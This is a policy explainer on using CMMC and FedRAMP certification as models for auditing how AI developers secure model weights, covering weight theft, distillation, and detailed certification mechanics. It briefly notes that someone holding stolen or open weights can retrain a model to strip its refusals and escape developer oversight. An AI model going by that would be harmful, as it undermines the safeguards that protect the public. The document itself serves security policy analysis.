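# Defense contractor cybersecurity certification as a model for checking AI developers' security

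## Why would anyone certify an AI developer's security?

Security certification is a formal finding by an outside assessor that an organization meets a stated security standard. The United States has two large programs that apply this idea to private firms holding government information. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's program for checking whether defense contractors protect the sensitive but unclassified information they receive or produce. A contractor must reach a set CMMC level to win certain contracts. On 13 July 2026, however, the Pentagon suspended the stage built on outside assessors, and it now relies on self-assessments and some government-led ones, according to the *About CMMC* page of the Department of War (the name the Pentagon has used since 2025). The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services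 that federal agencies use. Private assessors examine those services against security baselines of differing strictness, such as Low and Moderate.

AI developers hold an asset that may call for the same kind of check: the weights of their models.

### What a thief gets

A company trains an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs improve. The final numbers, called the model's weights, hold what the model has learned. They are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without its developer.

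RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, focused its study of AI security on weights because they concentrate so much expense in one object. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but still needs computers to run the model on and the model's architecture (its structure before training begins). The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that rate, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

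The thief also gets the model without its supervision. Users of a "closed" model such as Anthropic's Claude don't have the weights. They send requests to computers that the company controls, so the company can refuse a request, record it, or close the account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case from 2026 in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. A company can't do any of this when someone else is running the model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, "those safeguards are gone." He was talking about models that companies give away, but a thief with a stolen copy is in the same technical position and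 can retrain the model to remove any refusals the developer built into it.

Rules about how people may use a model fail for much the same reason. A law might require a developer to block certain requests or watch for patterns of misuse, and the developer can comply because the traffic passes through its servers. The law may still formally apply to a foreign intelligence service running a stolen copy in its own data center, but nobody can detect or punish a violation there. The developer cannot recall the copy either. Citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. Protection against theft therefore has to be in place beforehand, which is the basic argument for checking a developer's security in advance rather than investigating after a loss.

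The argument does not apply to models whose weights are already public, which RAND left out of its study. It also weakens if free models come close to closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best American models overall but beats some of them on particular tasks. Even perfect protection of the weights would not stop a competitor from questioning a model millions of times and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Six Chinese companies have done this to American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness," according to a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

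### What outsiders can see

Customers and regulators have little information about how well a developer guards its weights, partly for the legitimate reason that a detailed description of the defenses would help an attacker. RAND accepted that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share. But it also saw a danger in leaving the matter entirely to them, because one team's idiosyncratic view of the threat could have consequences well beyond its own company.

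Publishing more would help only up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that many of the relevant details should stay confidential and that reading them takes expertise most of the public lacks. Some developers do let outside assessors see non-public information, but usually under one-off contracts whose terms stay private, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. (Several of the authors work at organizations that assess AI models, METR and Apollo Research among them, so they have some interest in the conclusion that the world needs more assessment.)

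The public tends to learn about AI developers' security from leaks, court cases and friendly hackers. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the matter, who described years of internal warnings about lax security at OpenAI, some from before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The sources are anonymous, and the complaints concern technical know-how more than model weights. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and nation-states. But if the account is right, staff and directors knew for years about weaknesses that customers and governments had no regular way to discover.

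In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device in a conference room. His lawyer pointed out in Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* that he was charged under a recording statute, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly reached model weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic-language summary of a Vox article. That may well be true, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it.

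The hackers' evidence that model weights are poorly protected is suggestive but indirect. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026. According to Lebanon24, the founders of a startup called Cathedral needed less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's internal Slack messages. But a company can have an insecure chat system and still protect its model weights well, and an outsider cannot tell whether that is the case here.

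The closest thing to a public measurement of model-weight security comes from RAND's scale of five security levels, in which each higher level is meant to withstand more capable attackers. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, counts 38 ways to attack weights and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. RAND built the scale largely on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies (those with the most capable models), so it rests on informed judgment more than on a record of break-ins. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). If the report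 is correct, both companies are some way short of the security RAND thought necessary against the most capable states. But EconoTimes' summary of the report gives neither the reviewers' names nor their methods, so a reader cannot judge how reliable the ratings are, which is the sort of problem that certification is supposed to solve.

### Three ways to check

A government that requires a firm to protect something can take the firm's word that it does, send its own inspectors, or rely on a certificate from a private third party. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's private assessors, set out these three options in a letter to the Pentagon in August 2026. It strongly favors the third, which is unsurprising because its purpose is to run such a system.

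Self-assessment is the cheapest option and draws on the people who know the systems best, but those people are grading their own work. The Cyber AB, which has to meet the same security standard as the contractors, admitted that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed. It blamed a familiar conflict of interest, because security staff who report a gap to their bosses are reporting what looks like their own failure. This explanation supports The Cyber AB's own case for outside assessors, but it is plausible and does not depend on anyone lying.

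Government inspectors have no commercial tie to the firm, and they may know things about foreign attackers that a private assessor does not. The Cyber AB praises the Pentagon's own assessment team, DIBCAC, but says it is infeasible to build such a team large enough for the whole defense industry. This objection is much weaker for AI, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. The harder constraint for AI is technical expertise. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough of it or be able to keep up as the technology changes.

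Third-party certification moves the work to private firms, whose numbers can grow with demand, and gives everyone else a result they can use without seeing the confidential details. But if the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor, it can shop around for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues, who favor outside audits, worry about this and want both disclosure of financial relationships and experiments with other ways of paying. They also warn that audits can become a "checkbox exercise," in which a firm satisfies the wording of each requirement without becoming much more secure.

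In practice, governments mix these methods. CMMC's design uses all of them, but after the July suspension the Pentagon fell back on the first two.

### The parts of a certification scheme

Any certification scheme needs a standard, a written list of what the firm must do. For contractors that handle the more sensitive kind of unclassified information, CMMC uses the National Institute of Standards and Technology's SP 800-171. Revision 2 contains 110 requirements, which assessors check as 320 smaller points.

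The scheme also needs a boundary that sets which systems, people and sites the assessment covers. Assessors don't examine anything outside it, so a firm has a strong incentive to draw it narrowly. The Cyber AB did so itself by building a separate enclave in a Microsoft cloud service for the government information it holds. A narrow boundary suits model weights better than most secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a developer can keep weights on central, secured servers, while the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Even if a certificate reliably showed that the weights were secure, the know-how could still be exposed.

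An assessor compares what is inside the boundary with the standard. A separate body has to oversee assessors, with the power to withdraw their authorization if their work is poor. In CMMC that body is The Cyber AB. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

A firm that passes its assessment gets a certificate with a fixed term. CMMC Level 2 status, which is tied to the 110 requirements, lasts three years. Systems change much faster than that, so a scheme needs some checking between assessments. CMMC's check is fairly light. A senior official must affirm every year that the firm still complies, and the status lapses if nobody does. Brundage and colleagues think an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they would add automated monitoring and fresh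 reviews after major changes.

Finally, false statements have to carry a penalty. American contractors who lie about their security risk prosecution under the False Claims Act, which penalizes firms that deceive the government to get paid. The Cyber AB maintains that this threat did not make contractors assess themselves honestly. It has a stake in that claim, and inspection results are better evidence.

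### Contractors and AI developers

AI developers and defense contractors have similar security problems. Both are private companies that hold something foreign governments want, and they keep it on computers they bought and run to suit their business. The attackers overlap, since the intelligence services that go after weapons designs have obvious reasons to want the best AI models. In both cases, much of the harm from a theft may fall on soldiers or the general public rather than on the company.

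Defense contractors and AI developers both face pressures that can weaken security. Contractors complain about the price of compliance, while AI companies more often face pressure to move quickly. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

The main difference is that CMMC and FedRAMP protect the government's information, while model weights belong to the developer. The government can set conditions because it is the customer, and a contractor that does not want the assessment can decline the work. But an AI company could train a dangerous model without ever signing a federal contract.

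An AI developer whose model weights are stolen loses its own investment, so it has a commercial reason to guard them that a defense contractor holding someone else's drawings may lack. But this incentive reflects only the developer's losses, not the public's, so it may lead to less protection against a hostile state than a government would want.

Without a contract, the government has no award to withhold, and the False Claims Act rarely applies if no public money is paid. A certification scheme for AI developers would have to rely instead on a statute, a condition on the government's own purchases of AI, or pressure from customers and insurers who refuse to deal with an uncertified company.

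## How does CMMC work?

Most of the security rules CMMC checks are older than the program. A clause in the Pentagon's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), applied them to defense contractors, and for years a contractor only had to promise to follow them. CMMC added required levels, deadlines for fixing gaps and, for some contracts, an outside assessor.

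### From a promise to a certificate

The clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, protects controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that a law, regulation or policy requires its holders to protect. Engineering drawings, technical specifications and source code can qualify. The Pentagon extended the clause to every category of CUI in a rule published in the Federal Register (2016). The current text, DFARS's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), set a deadline of 31 December 2017 for contractors to implement NIST SP 800-171 on their own systems that hold CUI. A contractor that discovers a cyber incident must report it to the Pentagon within 72 hours and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case investigators want them.

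The clause does not require an outsider to check the contractor's security before work begins. For contracts awarded before October 2017, the contractor had to tell the Pentagon within 30 days of the award which requirements it had not yet met. A contractor that signed a later contract was simply promising to comply.

In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently keep that promise, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Congress then ordered the Pentagon to develop a consistent framework for the industry's cybersecurity. An interim rule that took effect on 30 November 2020 put the first version of CMMC into contracts. That version had five levels, and contractors objected to its complexity, the number of requirements and especially the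 price of outside assessments. Many of the complaints came from small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the defense industry. In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler version, which cut the levels to three and let more firms assess themselves, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

Turning the new version into binding regulation took another four years because the Pentagon needed two rules. The first, finished in October 2024, set up the program. The second let contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, require a CMMC level. It took effect on 10 November 2025, almost eight years after the deadline for implementing SP 800-171. The second rule also brought the program's main sanction into force. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a contracting officer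 will not award a contract, exercise an option or extend the work if the firm lacks a current passing result.

Phase 1 began on that date, and in it the Pentagon asks mainly for self-assessments. The Pentagon planned to start requiring outside certification at Level 2 a year later (Phase 2), add Level 3 in November 2027 and cover all applicable contracts from November 2028. Because it suspended Phase 2 in July 2026, outside certification never became a general condition of winning defense work. The description below follows the rule as it stood in June 2026.

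### The three levels

Level 1 is for firms that hold only federal contract information, which is non-public information that the government provides, or that a firm produces for it, under a contract. The firm must meet 15 basic requirements, assess itself every year and report the result. It cannot pass by promising to meet a requirement later.

Level 2 is for firms that hold CUI and consists of the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. These fall into 14 families, such as access control, staff training, incident response and physical protection. Firms have a fair amount of discretion in how they meet the requirements. Where one says "periodically", for instance, the firm picks the interval, up to one year. Some Level 2 contracts accept a self-assessment every three years, while others require a certification assessment by a C3PAO, a private firm authorized to carry one out. According to GAO, the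 type of assessment depends on whether the CUI is related to defense.

CMMC uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171, from February 2020, even though NIST has since issued Revision 3. The DFARS clause normally requires contractors to follow whichever revision is in effect when the government invites bids. Shortly before Revision 3 came out, however, the Pentagon ordered contractors to keep following Revision 2, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *“Miss Me with Rev. 3,” Says DoD* (2024) explains. This spared contractors a sudden change in requirements, but it means they are checked against an older text.

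Level 3 is meant for the Pentagon's most critical programs and technologies. It adds 24 requirements to the 110, chosen from the 35 in a companion standard, NIST SP 800-172. NIST wrote those for "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who keep trying and adapt to defenses. The added requirements, listed in the eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the government's online copy of the rule, require much more of a firm's daily operations than Level 2 does. The firm must run a security operations center around the clock, have an incident team it can deploy within 24 hours, search its systems for intruders who have slipped past the defenses, and conduct penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in) at least once a year. The Pentagon's own assessors at DIBCAC conduct the assessment, and they accept only firms that already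 hold a final Level 2 certificate for the same systems.

Program managers at the Pentagon decide which level a contract needs. They are supposed to consider how critical the work is, how likely the information is to be lost, and how much damage a security failure would do. The invitation to bid then states the level. Purchases solely of commercial off-the-shelf products are exempt. Senior acquisition officials can also waive the CMMC requirement in limited circumstances, which removes the check but not the contractor's duty to follow the underlying security rules.

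### One Level 2 certification, step by step

Consider a machine shop that makes aircraft parts from drawings marked as CUI, under a contract that calls for a C3PAO's certificate.

The shop first has to set the assessment boundary by sorting its equipment into categories:

- The server and workstations that hold the drawings are CUI assets. The assessor checks them against all the Level 2 requirements.
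- The firewall and the system that collects security logs are security protection assets. The assessor checks them against the requirements relevant to the protection they provide.
- Office laptops that could open the drawings, but that company policy keeps away from them, are "contractor risk managed assets". The assessor reads how the shop manages them and, if the paperwork is adequate, normally stops there.
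- The computer-controlled milling machines are specialized assets, a category for equipment that can handle CUI but that nobody can fully secure. The assessor reviews only the documentation.
- A payroll system on a separate network, with no access to the drawings, is out of scope. The shop has to be ready to justify leaving it out.

These categories keep the cost down, but they also mean that assessors look less closely at some places where a drawing might end up. An assessor with concerns about the office laptops may make a limited check, but under the rule this must not materially lengthen the assessment or raise its price. The milling machines get even less scrutiny, although a shop may well load CUI onto them every day. (At Level 3, DIBCAC assesses both groups against that level's extra requirements.) In September 2026, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made the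 related complaint that CMMC did not address "how to build cyber resilience for a manufacturing line," according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*.

The shop then writes a system security plan, which describes what is inside the boundary, how the systems connect to one another and to the outside, and how the shop meets each requirement. The assessor works from this plan throughout and cannot complete the assessment without an up-to-date version.

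The assessors work through the 320 smaller points, which NIST calls assessment objectives. For example, the requirement to limit system access to authorized users, programs and devices has six objectives. Three cover whether the shop has identified who and what is authorized, and three cover whether it keeps everyone and everything else out. Under NIST's assessment guide, SP 800-171A, assessors can examine documents and settings, interview staff, or test a control by watching what happens when someone uses it. For the access requirement, they might read the list of approved accounts, ask an administrator how people get added to it, and then try to log in with the account of someone who has left.

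A contractor meets a requirement only if it satisfies every applicable objective under that requirement. The assessor treats objectives that don't apply to the contractor as met. Evidence must be final, so a draft policy does not count.

Two exceptions soften this. The first covers equipment that the shop cannot feasibly make compliant, such as a test rig that has to copy an old system used in the field. If the security plan describes the problem and any measures taken to limit it, the assessor scores the requirement as met. The second covers temporary deficiencies that arise after the shop has put a control in place, such as a security patch that has not yet gone through government validation. These also count as met if the shop has a written plan and shows progress. Both exceptions are practical, since no working network is ever perfectly up to date, but they mean that a firm with a perfect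 score may still have known weaknesses. The rule sets no standard limit on how long a temporary deficiency can last.

If the assessor finds a requirement unmet, the shop can offer more evidence during the assessment and for ten business days afterward, as long as it has not received the findings report. The C3PAO then uploads the result for each objective to a Pentagon database, which sends the shop's status to the Supplier Performance Risk System, where the Pentagon keeps contractors' CMMC results. The shop keeps its evidence for six years. It also computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and the C3PAO uploads the hashes. An investigator can use them years later to check whether the shop has changed the evidence, but not whether the evidence was truthful.

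A shop that meets every requirement receives final status. One with a few minor gaps may receive conditional status, which lets it win contracts while it follows a remediation plan, a dated list of the gaps it promises to fix. It has 180 days to fix them and have the work confirmed by a C3PAO, which reassesses only the unmet requirements. If the shop misses the deadline, its status expires and it cannot win more contracts at that level until it earns a new one. The Pentagon can also use the ordinary contractual remedies on the shop's existing contracts.

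If a firm began with conditional status, its certificate's three-year term runs from the conditional date, so a firm that used all 180 days would have about two and a half years left. The senior official must affirm compliance after each assessment and every year. Under DFARS's *Contractor Compliance With the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Level Requirements* (2025), a status stops being current if the firm's compliance has changed since the assessment, but the person who attests that it has not changed works for the firm. Between assessments, the main outside check is a visit from DIBCAC, which the Pentagon can order if it has reason to doubt a certificate, including after a report from someone who knows the firm's security. DIBCAC's finding overrides the C3PAO's.

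### How the points work

The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* starts every firm at 110 points and subtracts points for each unmet requirement. A firm loses five points if the gap could lead to "significant exploitation of the network" or the theft of CUI, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect.

The rule gives partial credit for two requirements, multi-factor authentication and encryption. Multi-factor authentication requires users to prove their identity in a second way besides a password. A firm that has none loses five points, and a firm that uses it only for remote users and administrators loses three. A firm also loses five points if it doesn't encrypt CUI where it should, and three if its encryption has not passed the government's validation process, known as FIPS.

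A count of the lists in the rule gives 42 requirements worth five points, 14 worth three and 51 worth one, plus the two with partial credit. The remaining requirement is the security plan itself, which has no point value because an assessment can't take place without it. A firm that met only that requirement would score minus 203.

To get conditional status, a firm must score at least 88 points, which is 80 percent of the maximum, and every requirement it fails must be one it can defer. It can defer only one-point requirements, except that it can also defer the encryption requirement if its encryption is in use but not validated. It can never defer five of the one-point requirements: controlling connections to outside systems, keeping CUI off public websites, escorting visitors, logging physical access, and managing keys and other access devices. All five are also Level 1 requirements, and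 Level 1 allows no deferrals.

The table applies these rules to six imaginary firms. The one-point gaps in it are all ones that a firm may defer.

| What the firm has not done | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 110 | Final status |
| Ten one-point requirements; its encryption is not validated | 97 | Conditional status, 180 days to fix the gaps |
| Twenty-two one-point requirements | 88 | Conditional status, 180 days to fix the gaps |
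| Twenty-three one-point requirements | 87 | No status |
| It does not scan its systems for vulnerabilities (five points) | 105 | No status |
| Only remote users and administrators have multi-factor authentication (three points) | 107 | No status |

The firm with 107 points fails and the firm with 88 passes conditionally because the Pentagon is willing to wait for a firm to fix many small gaps, but won't send CUI to a firm with even one serious gap. A list of a firm's unmet requirements would be more informative than its score for anyone deciding whether to trust it with sensitive information.

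Level 3 scoring is simpler because each of the 24 extra requirements is worth one point. A firm must meet at least 20 of them to reach the 80 percent threshold for conditional status. Those 20 must include seven specific requirements, among them a security operations center and an incident response team.

### Subcontractors and outside services

A weapons program can involve many layers of suppliers, and a thief can steal a drawing from any company that has a copy. The CMMC requirements therefore pass down from the prime contractor, which deals with the Pentagon directly, to every subcontractor that handles protected information. Before awarding a subcontract, a company must make sure that the supplier has a current CMMC status at the right level, and the supplier must do the same with its own suppliers.

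The level a subcontractor needs depends on the information it receives. If our machine shop sends a plating company finished parts and only non-public order details, the plating company needs only a Level 1 self-assessment. If the shop also sends the CUI drawings, the plating company needs at least a Level 2 self-assessment, or a C3PAO's certificate if the prime contract requires one. This gives companies a good reason to share fewer drawings, which probably helps security in itself.

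The rule is looser at Level 3. When the prime contract requires that level, a subcontractor that handles CUI needs only a Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO, unless the Pentagon specifies otherwise for that contract. A supplier may therefore hold CUI from one of the most critical programs without any of the 24 protections designed for the most capable attackers.

Many small firms pay an outside provider to run their computers, and CMMC's rules for these providers depend on what data they hold. A cloud service that stores the shop's CUI must have FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate baseline or higher, or meet equivalent requirements. If a non-cloud provider handles CUI on its own equipment, as a local company that manages the shop's servers might, the C3PAO examines its services as part of the shop's assessment. A provider that holds no CUI but has security data, such as logs or passwords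 to the shop's systems, is also within the boundary, because an attacker could use that data to reach the drawings. The assessor checks that provider's services against the requirements relevant to the protection they provide.

The shop and the provider have to write down which of them is responsible for each requirement. Otherwise each could assume the other was, say, reviewing the logs. A provider with many defense customers can volunteer for its own CMMC certification, which reduces the work in each customer's assessment. A shop that uses an authorized cloud service still needs its own assessment, because the equipment it uses to connect to the service stays inside the boundary.

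As of autumn 2026, CMMC requires only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. On 3 September, the Department of War told contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from existing contracts and open solicitations, according to MeriTalk. The department notes that contractors that hold CUI must still meet DFARS 252.204-7012.

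## How does FedRAMP work?

CMMC's rule on cloud storage depends on FedRAMP, an older security program that reaches its decisions differently. The federal government created FedRAMP in 2011, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). It was meant to end duplicated work. Each agency is responsible for the security of its own information systems, including the commercial services they rely on, but a cloud service is much the same for every customer. If 20 agencies wanted the same email service, 20 teams might ask the provider the same questions and test the same servers. Under FedRAMP, an assessor examines the service once against a common standard, and every agency can reuse the results.

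A team in the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program. Congress gave it a new legal basis at the end of 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act. The Act created a "presumption of adequacy", meaning that an agency should normally treat a FedRAMP assessment as good enough. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of its current rules, prohibits an agency from adding its own security requirements unless the agency's head, or someone the head authorizes, finds a demonstrable need.

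In July 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, replaced FedRAMP's earlier guidance with memorandum M-24-15. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* lists the memorandum's four goals for the program: concentrate on the security features that matter most, offer more routes to approval so that the number of available services grows quickly, automate the handling of assessments, and stop pushing companies to build separate versions of their products for the government. These separate "gov clouds" are expensive, and they make assessments less useful to other customers, because the assessor examines the government version while everyone else uses the commercial one.

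### The traditional route

The older process is called Rev5, after Revision 5 of NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls it uses. Suppose the Department of Agriculture wants to buy a company's online document storage service.

The company first determines the service's impact level (Low, Moderate or High), which reflects how much harm a security failure could do to the agencies using it. The level determines the baseline, which is the set of controls the service needs. Higher levels require more controls and stricter ones. NIST derived the 110 requirements of SP 800-171 from the same catalog as these controls, so FedRAMP and CMMC overlap considerably.

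Next, the company writes a system security plan covering every control. FedRAMP long supplied Word and Excel templates for this, and the complete package could run to hundreds or thousands of pages, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026).

The company also hires a 3PAO, a private firm that FedRAMP recognizes as an assessor. The 3PAO writes an assessment plan, tests the service, and collects evidence such as screenshots of settings. It then delivers a report with an overall recommendation. Any weaknesses that remain go into a remediation plan.

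An official at the Department of Agriculture reviews the package and decides whether to grant an authorization to operate, a formal decision to use the service despite its known risks. The package then goes to FedRAMP, which checks that it is complete and lists the service as approved in its public marketplace. After that, the Department of Agriculture has the same role as any other customer. A second agency can use the same package to make its own decision without ordering a new assessment.

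Finding the first agency, known as the sponsor, was often the hard part. Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, said in 2026 that sponsorship "was a barrier that a lot of cloud service providers ran into," FedTech reports. The sponsor does most of the work and later agencies benefit, so each agency has a reason to wait for another to go first. Sponsors can also withdraw. In January 2026, FedRAMP (2026) proposed a temporary route for companies that had unexpectedly lost their sponsors in 2025.

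FedRAMP's own final review became another bottleneck. To clear the backlog, FedRAMP moved nearly all of its staff onto reviews (FedRAMP, 2025). Its board also told reviewers to stop trying to remove every risk themselves and instead make sure that agencies had the information to judge the risk. By July 2025, FedRAMP had authorized more than 100 services in six months, and a typical review took less than five weeks (FedRAMP, 2025).

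Those five weeks cover only the last step. C1Secure (2026) estimates that the whole traditional route takes 12 to 15 months and reports about 500 authorized services in July 2026. Because the company sells software for FedRAMP's newer process, it gains from making the old route look slow, and its time estimate is best treated as rough.

### Accepting a risk

The official's signature is the main difference between FedRAMP and CMMC. Under CMMC, a machine shop that scores 87 gets no status at Level 2, even if its gaps are harmless in practice. A FedRAMP official can approve a service despite a known weakness. One agency might reasonably accept that weakness for storing public documents while another reasonably refuses it for medical records.

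FedRAMP takes no part in that judgment. It grants no authorization to operate and, in its own words, does not "accept any risk on behalf of the federal government". FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people, inside and outside government, took a FedRAMP authorization to mean that the risk had been accepted for every agency. To end the confusion, the program now calls its own decision a "certification" and leaves the word "authorization" to the agencies.

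The confusion matters because the system works only if officials weigh the risk themselves. An official who believes FedRAMP has already done so may sign without reading much of the package, and the presumption of adequacy makes this easier. The government would then have neither a firm pass mark, as in CMMC, nor the careful judgment that is supposed to replace it.

FedRAMP's remediation plans for unfixed weaknesses were also much looser than CMMC's 180-day plans. FedRAMP itself concluded that providers "mostly used" them to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods. Its 2026 rules replace the plans with a list of weaknesses the provider has accepted. The list gives a more honest picture, but unlike a remediation plan, it doesn't commit the provider to a date.

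If a provider breaks the rules, FedRAMP has few ways to respond. It has no contract with the provider, and it describes its enforcement powers as minimal beyond asking for corrective action. It can take the certification away, but how serious a threat that is depends on how many federal customers the provider has.

### What 20x asks for instead

In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a replacement for the traditional Rev5 process. Rev5 applies controls designed for the government's own computer systems to commercial products. Under 20x, a provider uses data from its running service to show that its existing security practices work.

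The provider organizes this evidence around Key Security Indicators, short statements of the outcomes it must demonstrate. C1Secure counts 46 of them, grouped into 10 themes. When FedRAMP proposed the first set for its Low level, it described them as a layer that summarizes the existing SP 800-53 controls.

For example, a provider on the traditional route describes in writing how it meets each staff training control. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) covers many of the same controls, but it requires the provider to keep reviewing whether the training is effective, including the special training for developers, incident responders and employees in high-risk roles. A provider might report what share of its staff finished the course and how many of them later clicked on a fake phishing email, a number much more useful than a description of the course.

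For technical controls, the evidence can come directly from the system. For example, software could check every administrator account each hour and report any that lacks multi-factor authentication. The provider must automate much of this collection, which is also meant to keep a certificate from becoming outdated. The provider documents its decisions, measurements and supporting material in a "Security Decision Record", which replaces the security plan. FedRAMP says it made this change because it wants to judge what providers have done, and "their plans are not particularly relevant."

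FedRAMP mostly lets providers choose their own measurements. The guidance in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* is "intentionally vague" about what a provider should do for each indicator, because services differ so much. FedRAMP expects companies to compete by publishing better measurements than their rivals. This could work if agencies have people with the time and skill to compare the measurements. Otherwise, providers have an incentive to choose measurements that make them look good, and two companies' results for the same indicator may not be comparable.

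Rev5 providers are getting more freedom too. Many SP 800-53 controls leave a blank for details such as how often a company must review its user accounts. FedRAMP used to fill in most of the blanks, but now it expects providers to do so. It also now requires government-validated encryption only for sensitive data, and it no longer assumes that all federal customer data is sensitive.

### The assessor and the sponsor under 20x

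Private assessors still examine the service under 20x, but they have less influence over the outcome. FedRAMP divides their work into verification, which means checking whether the provider did what it documented, and validation, which means checking whether this had the intended result. In the training example, an assessor would verify that the provider runs its phishing tests and then judge whether the results show that the training works. The assessor should inspect the live service, talk to its engineers and trace important claims back to the original data.

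The assessor no longer tells the government whether to approve the service. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* drops that recommendation in its guidance for assessors, along with the separate assessment plan and report. The assessor gives its findings to the provider, which puts them in its own record, and the assessor must then check that the provider hasn't changed their meaning. Assessors also may not enforce "ghost rules", meaning expectations that FedRAMP never wrote down.

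A provider no longer needs a sponsor and applies directly to FedRAMP. FedRAMP staff review the evidence with the provider and the assessor, then decide whether to certify the service. Each agency that wants to use the service must still grant its own authorization to operate.

FedRAMP states that certification "does not determine how secure a cloud service provider is". Its certificates now come in four classes, which differ in how much information the provider must share and how much reporting and maintenance it commits to. FedRAMP 20x is therefore more like a disclosure that outsiders have checked than a certificate that a firm has reached a given level of security. An agency can learn a lot from a Class C package, but it still has to decide whether the service is secure enough.

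| Class | Old level | Intended use | Main routes in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | First step into the federal market | Direct application, through 20x or Rev5 |
| B | Low | Small-scale or light use | Direct application through 20x, or Rev5 with a sponsor |
| C | Moderate | Services used across a whole agency | Direct application through 20x, or Rev5 with a sponsor |
| D | High | Services whose failure could cripple an agency or cost lives | Rev5 with a sponsor |

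A few providers can also apply directly for Rev5 at Classes B and C, including those that lost their sponsors.

### How far 20x has got

The first 20x pilot drew more submissions than FedRAMP could handle. FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions in the summer of 2025 and finished reviewing only 13, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*. A second pilot, at the Moderate level, drew 14 qualifying submissions by the end of March 2026. FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules, which cover both 20x and Rev5, in June 2026 and began accepting regular 20x applications in August.

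FedRAMP granted the first Class A certification on 25 August. The first full Class C certification went to the AI search company Perplexity about two months later. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* notes that the final rules require more assurance than the pilots did, so the 26 companies with pilot certificates have met a lower standard. By early November there were seven Class A certifications, one full Class C, and no full Class B, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. Nearly 100 more products had started the process.

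It is harder to establish whether agencies rely on these certificates. FedTech reported that most had not yet reviewed a 20x package in May 2026. In November FedRAMP claimed "wide-scale usage across government" for the pilot products but admitted that it lacked the data to show this. Its marketplace used to display how many authorizations each service had received from agencies. In July 2026 FedRAMP stopped making its reuse figures public, although reuse is the purpose of the program.

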